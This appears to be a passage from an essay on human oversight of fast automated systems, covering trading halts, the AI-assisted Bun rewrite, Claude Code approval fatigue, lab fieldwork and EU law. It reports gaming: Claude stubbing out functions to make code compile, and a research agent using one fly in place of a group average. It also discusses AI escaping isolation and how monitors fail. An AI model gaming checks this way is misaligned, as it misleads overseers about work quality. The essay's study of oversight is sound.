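Officials chose these thresholds long before the pandemic, so nobody had to make the decision while prices were falling. The halt then slowed the market enough for people to find out what was happening without having to react any faster.

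A rule made in advance can also be bad. In January 2016 China began halting stock trading after falls of 5 and 7 per cent. The market reached both thresholds on two of the first four trading days, and regulators suspended the rule. Because the thresholds were so close together, traders who returned after the first halt had a reason to sell before the second. They were anticipating the controller, as firms anticipate a central bank. A market-wide halt would probably not have helped Knight, whose program bought some shares while it sold others.

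### Half a million lines in 11 days

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a much faster process that went well in May 2026. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun and works for Anthropic, used Anthropic's AI model Claude to translate Bun, a program for running JavaScript, into the programming language Rust. The original had 535,496 lines. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once, and at their fastest they wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. After 11 days, Sumner merged a change that added about a million lines. To read them all in that time, he would have had to read more than 60 lines a minute, day and night.

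Sumner checked the method instead. He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate common patterns, read the resulting guide himself, and tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. One copy of Claude wrote each change, and at least two others looked for faults in it without seeing the writer's reasoning. Bun's existing tests, which did not depend on the language Bun was written in, then made over a million checks on each of the main operating systems. Before merging, Sumner confirmed that the tests were really running and tried a number of commands himself.

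When something went wrong, Sumner usually had Claude change the instructions rather than the code. At one stage, Claude was replacing difficult functions with empty ones so that the program would compile, and writing long comments to justify its workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within a few hours. His corrections took hours, while the copies of Claude corrected individual lines in minutes, as in a firm where a manager sets targets for lower levels that work faster.

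The rewrite introduced 19 known regressions, which Bun's developers have since fixed. In one, an instruction ran in the debugging version but was missing from the version that users receive. In another, Claude left in a placeholder value that cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects reached that limit. Bun's developers have since run 11 rounds of AI security review and now test parts of the program continuously with generated inputs.

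This is a counterexample to premises 3 and 5 for one kind of work. Sumner has an interest in presenting Claude well, but people outside the company can check some of his claims. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found evidence of the new version inside his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. But the conditions were unusually good, because the old program defined the right behaviour exactly, people had spent years building the tests, and mistakes did no harm before someone fixed them. Someone who uses AI to run a hospital or an economy has no old version that defines the right result.

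### How people review AI agents

Most people who supervise agents can't rely on a million checks. Claude Code used to ask users for approval before running a command, unless they chose otherwise. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users approved 97 per cent of these requests.

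A high approval rate could mean that most commands are safe, so Anthropic also tested people on dangerous ones. According to the software company Hyrax, people stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 per cent, while an automatic classifier stopped 937, or 89 per cent. People stopped about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. They missed most of the dangerous commands even at the start, so fatigue explains only part of their poor performance.

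Slow reactions do not explain it, because the agent waits for an answer. These results show that people can lose effective control of a process even when it stops for them at every step. Users do seem to pay more attention to an agent's overall plan, which Hyrax reports they reject 39 per cent of the time. Measured as a data rate, a decision that goes one way 97 per cent of the time carries about 0.19 bits, while a decision on a plan carries about 0.96. But users may reject a plan because it is dull or expensive, so the rejection rate does not show that people are good at spotting dangerous plans.

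According to jc-aiwiki's summary of a February 2026 Anthropic study, new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while the most experienced users did so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. As they gain experience, users seem to move from approving each step to watching and stepping in, which is closer to supervisory control. The typical turn lasted 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1 per cent of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in three months.

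*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), as reposted by The Greek Courier, warns that some of the change may come from people adjusting the settings to suit preferences they already had. Interruptions also do not measure how many errors people catch, since a user may interrupt to ask for something different.

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh studied how people find mistakes by observing a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on routine research tasks. One agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off, by averaging each fly's speed and then averaging across the group. Instead, it used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at about the average speed, so the answer was within the permitted error, and the researchers discovered the shortcut only when they examined how the agent had worked.

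In another task, an agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground. The lead researcher checked a graph of the left and right legs, which should alternate as a fly walks. This takes a few seconds and catches some serious errors. But if the agent confuses a programming language that counts from zero with one that counts from one, every label is off by one video frame and the graph still looks plausible.

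Reading everything an agent did is often impractical. Passi and Singh describe a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words to answer a question about which two US presidents' birthplaces are furthest apart from west to east. Reading them at 240 words a minute takes about half an hour. Passi and Singh conclude that a "mismatch between system speed and human attention" makes it hard to monitor agents as they work. In the single-fly case, however, the agent had already finished and the researchers could take as long as they liked, but it was hard to know what to look for. A pause button is little use to someone who cannot tell when to press it, just as healthy muscles did not enable Wiener's patients with ataxia to stand.

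The fieldwork shows that checking the final answer does not catch all such mistakes. It covers only benchmark tasks in one laboratory, so it cannot establish how common the mistakes are.

### How long a law takes

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it became law in August 2024. The Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. This and the Act's other duties for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to December 2027. For AI built into products such as medical devices, the amendment postponed them from August 2027 to August 2028. Companies will therefore have to comply with the oversight requirement more than six and a half years after the proposal, or more than seven years for such products.

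Those six and a half years cannot validly be treated as the delay in a control loop, because nobody has specified what is growing or how strongly the law would respond to it. If they could, the limit for proportional correction would imply that the EU could not stabilise anything that doubled in less than about four and a half years, including most of what worries people about AI.

It also fails to separate the time needed to write a rule from the time the rule needs to work. A trading halt may take years to agree on, but once in place it acts within seconds. Once the high-risk duties apply, they will likewise cover new systems from the day companies offer them for sale, without a new law for each one. The slow start matters if harm occurs before the rules apply, or if the rules do not fit the systems that exist by then. Lawmakers can also adjust a draft while they are writing it. They added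 rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and those rules have applied since August 2025.

The amendment, which delayed the EU's AI law, took only about eight months from the Commission's proposal to its entry into force, so the EU can change that law fairly quickly. Supporters thought companies and the people writing technical standards needed more time, while opponents thought the public needed protection sooner. They disagreed about the target, so a faster legislative process would not have settled the matter.

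### Reviewing only what matters

Optimists reply that people do not need to follow every step. Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* recommends restricting what an agent can reach and reviewing its work before that work affects anything. The newsletter's author often did not understand Claude Code's requests and soon gave it blanket permission for common commands. Users can instead run a separate copy of an agent for each task, in an isolated environment with only the files it needs. They can delete the copy if the result is bad, and a company can release a good result to 1 per cent of its customers first.

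The newsletter extends this to decisions that lead to physical work. If an AI system designs a factory in five minutes and construction takes two years, a month of human review adds about 4 per cent to the total time. For such decisions, premise 3 is probably false because the process has a slow stage that people can use.

The method does not suit processes whose actions take effect at once, as Knight's orders did. It also requires reviewers who can recognise a bad result, and checking the output would not have exposed the problem with the analysis based on a single fly. Readers of the newsletter objected that a capable enough system could escape its isolated environment or persuade people to approve its plans. The author had already said that he did not really believe in superintelligence, so the disagreement is partly about how capable AI will become. Progress since then supports the readers'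 view. On one set of doctoral-level science questions, the World Economic Forum reports scores of about 94 per cent for the best model in 2026, 39 per cent for a leading model in late 2023 and about 65 per cent for human experts.

The newsletter also disputes premise 6. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues warned in 2024 that competition might force organisations to cut back on checking AI decisions. The newsletter replies that banks, hospitals and carmakers already accept slow reviews because mistakes are so damaging. Many do, but Knight, a regulated financial firm, had not required a second technician to check its new code. Firms that survive a loss like Knight's may learn to be more careful.

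### AI that oversees AI

Anthropic's test is good evidence that automatic review can beat tired people. The classifier missed about 11 per cent of the dangerous commands, while the testers missed 86 per cent. The classifier would let through more dangerous commands in total only if people ran about eight times as many commands as a result, and the same share were dangerous. Anthropic reports that business users of auto mode submit about 25 per cent more code changes, which is far below that. However, Anthropic sells the product it tested, and real dangers may differ from those in the test.

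Adding more automatic reviewers helps only if they make different mistakes. If one reviewer misses a tenth of all faults, two independent reviewers will together miss a hundredth. Two copies of the same model with the same blind spots may still miss a tenth. Sumner hid the writer's reasoning from his reviewers, which probably made them more independent, but they were all Claude. The tests were a different kind of check. Kulveit and colleagues also worry that people will have to depend on still more AI to review an AI system's decisions.

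Even with automatic review, Claude Code goes back to asking the user if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. The user then has to judge an unusual situation after a long period with little practice, which is the problem Bainbridge described in automated plants. The World Economic Forum proposes that professionals regularly work without AI, as pilots regularly fly without the autopilot. This would take up some of the time that AI saves, and firms under competitive pressure may not do this unless a regulator makes them.

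### Faster institutions

Governments could also act faster by using AI to analyse incidents and by deciding in advance who has the authority to stop a system and on what evidence. An official with that authority could order a halt in an afternoon, and the long discussion about causes could follow. In the example of the ten-day response, assigning authority in advance would shorten the two days that AI could not shorten.

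Someone would still have to decide what evidence justifies a halt, and a firm can review its own controls and wrongly believe that it meets a legal requirement, as Knight did. Preparation works best for dangers that people can describe beforehand. For other dangers, officials would first have to work out what was happening, which could take longer with a more powerful AI system.

Making institutions faster would also not solve the problem Kulveit and colleagues describe, which is mainly about incentives. A government that no longer needed its citizens' taxes or labour could respond to events within minutes and still have little reason to act in their interests.
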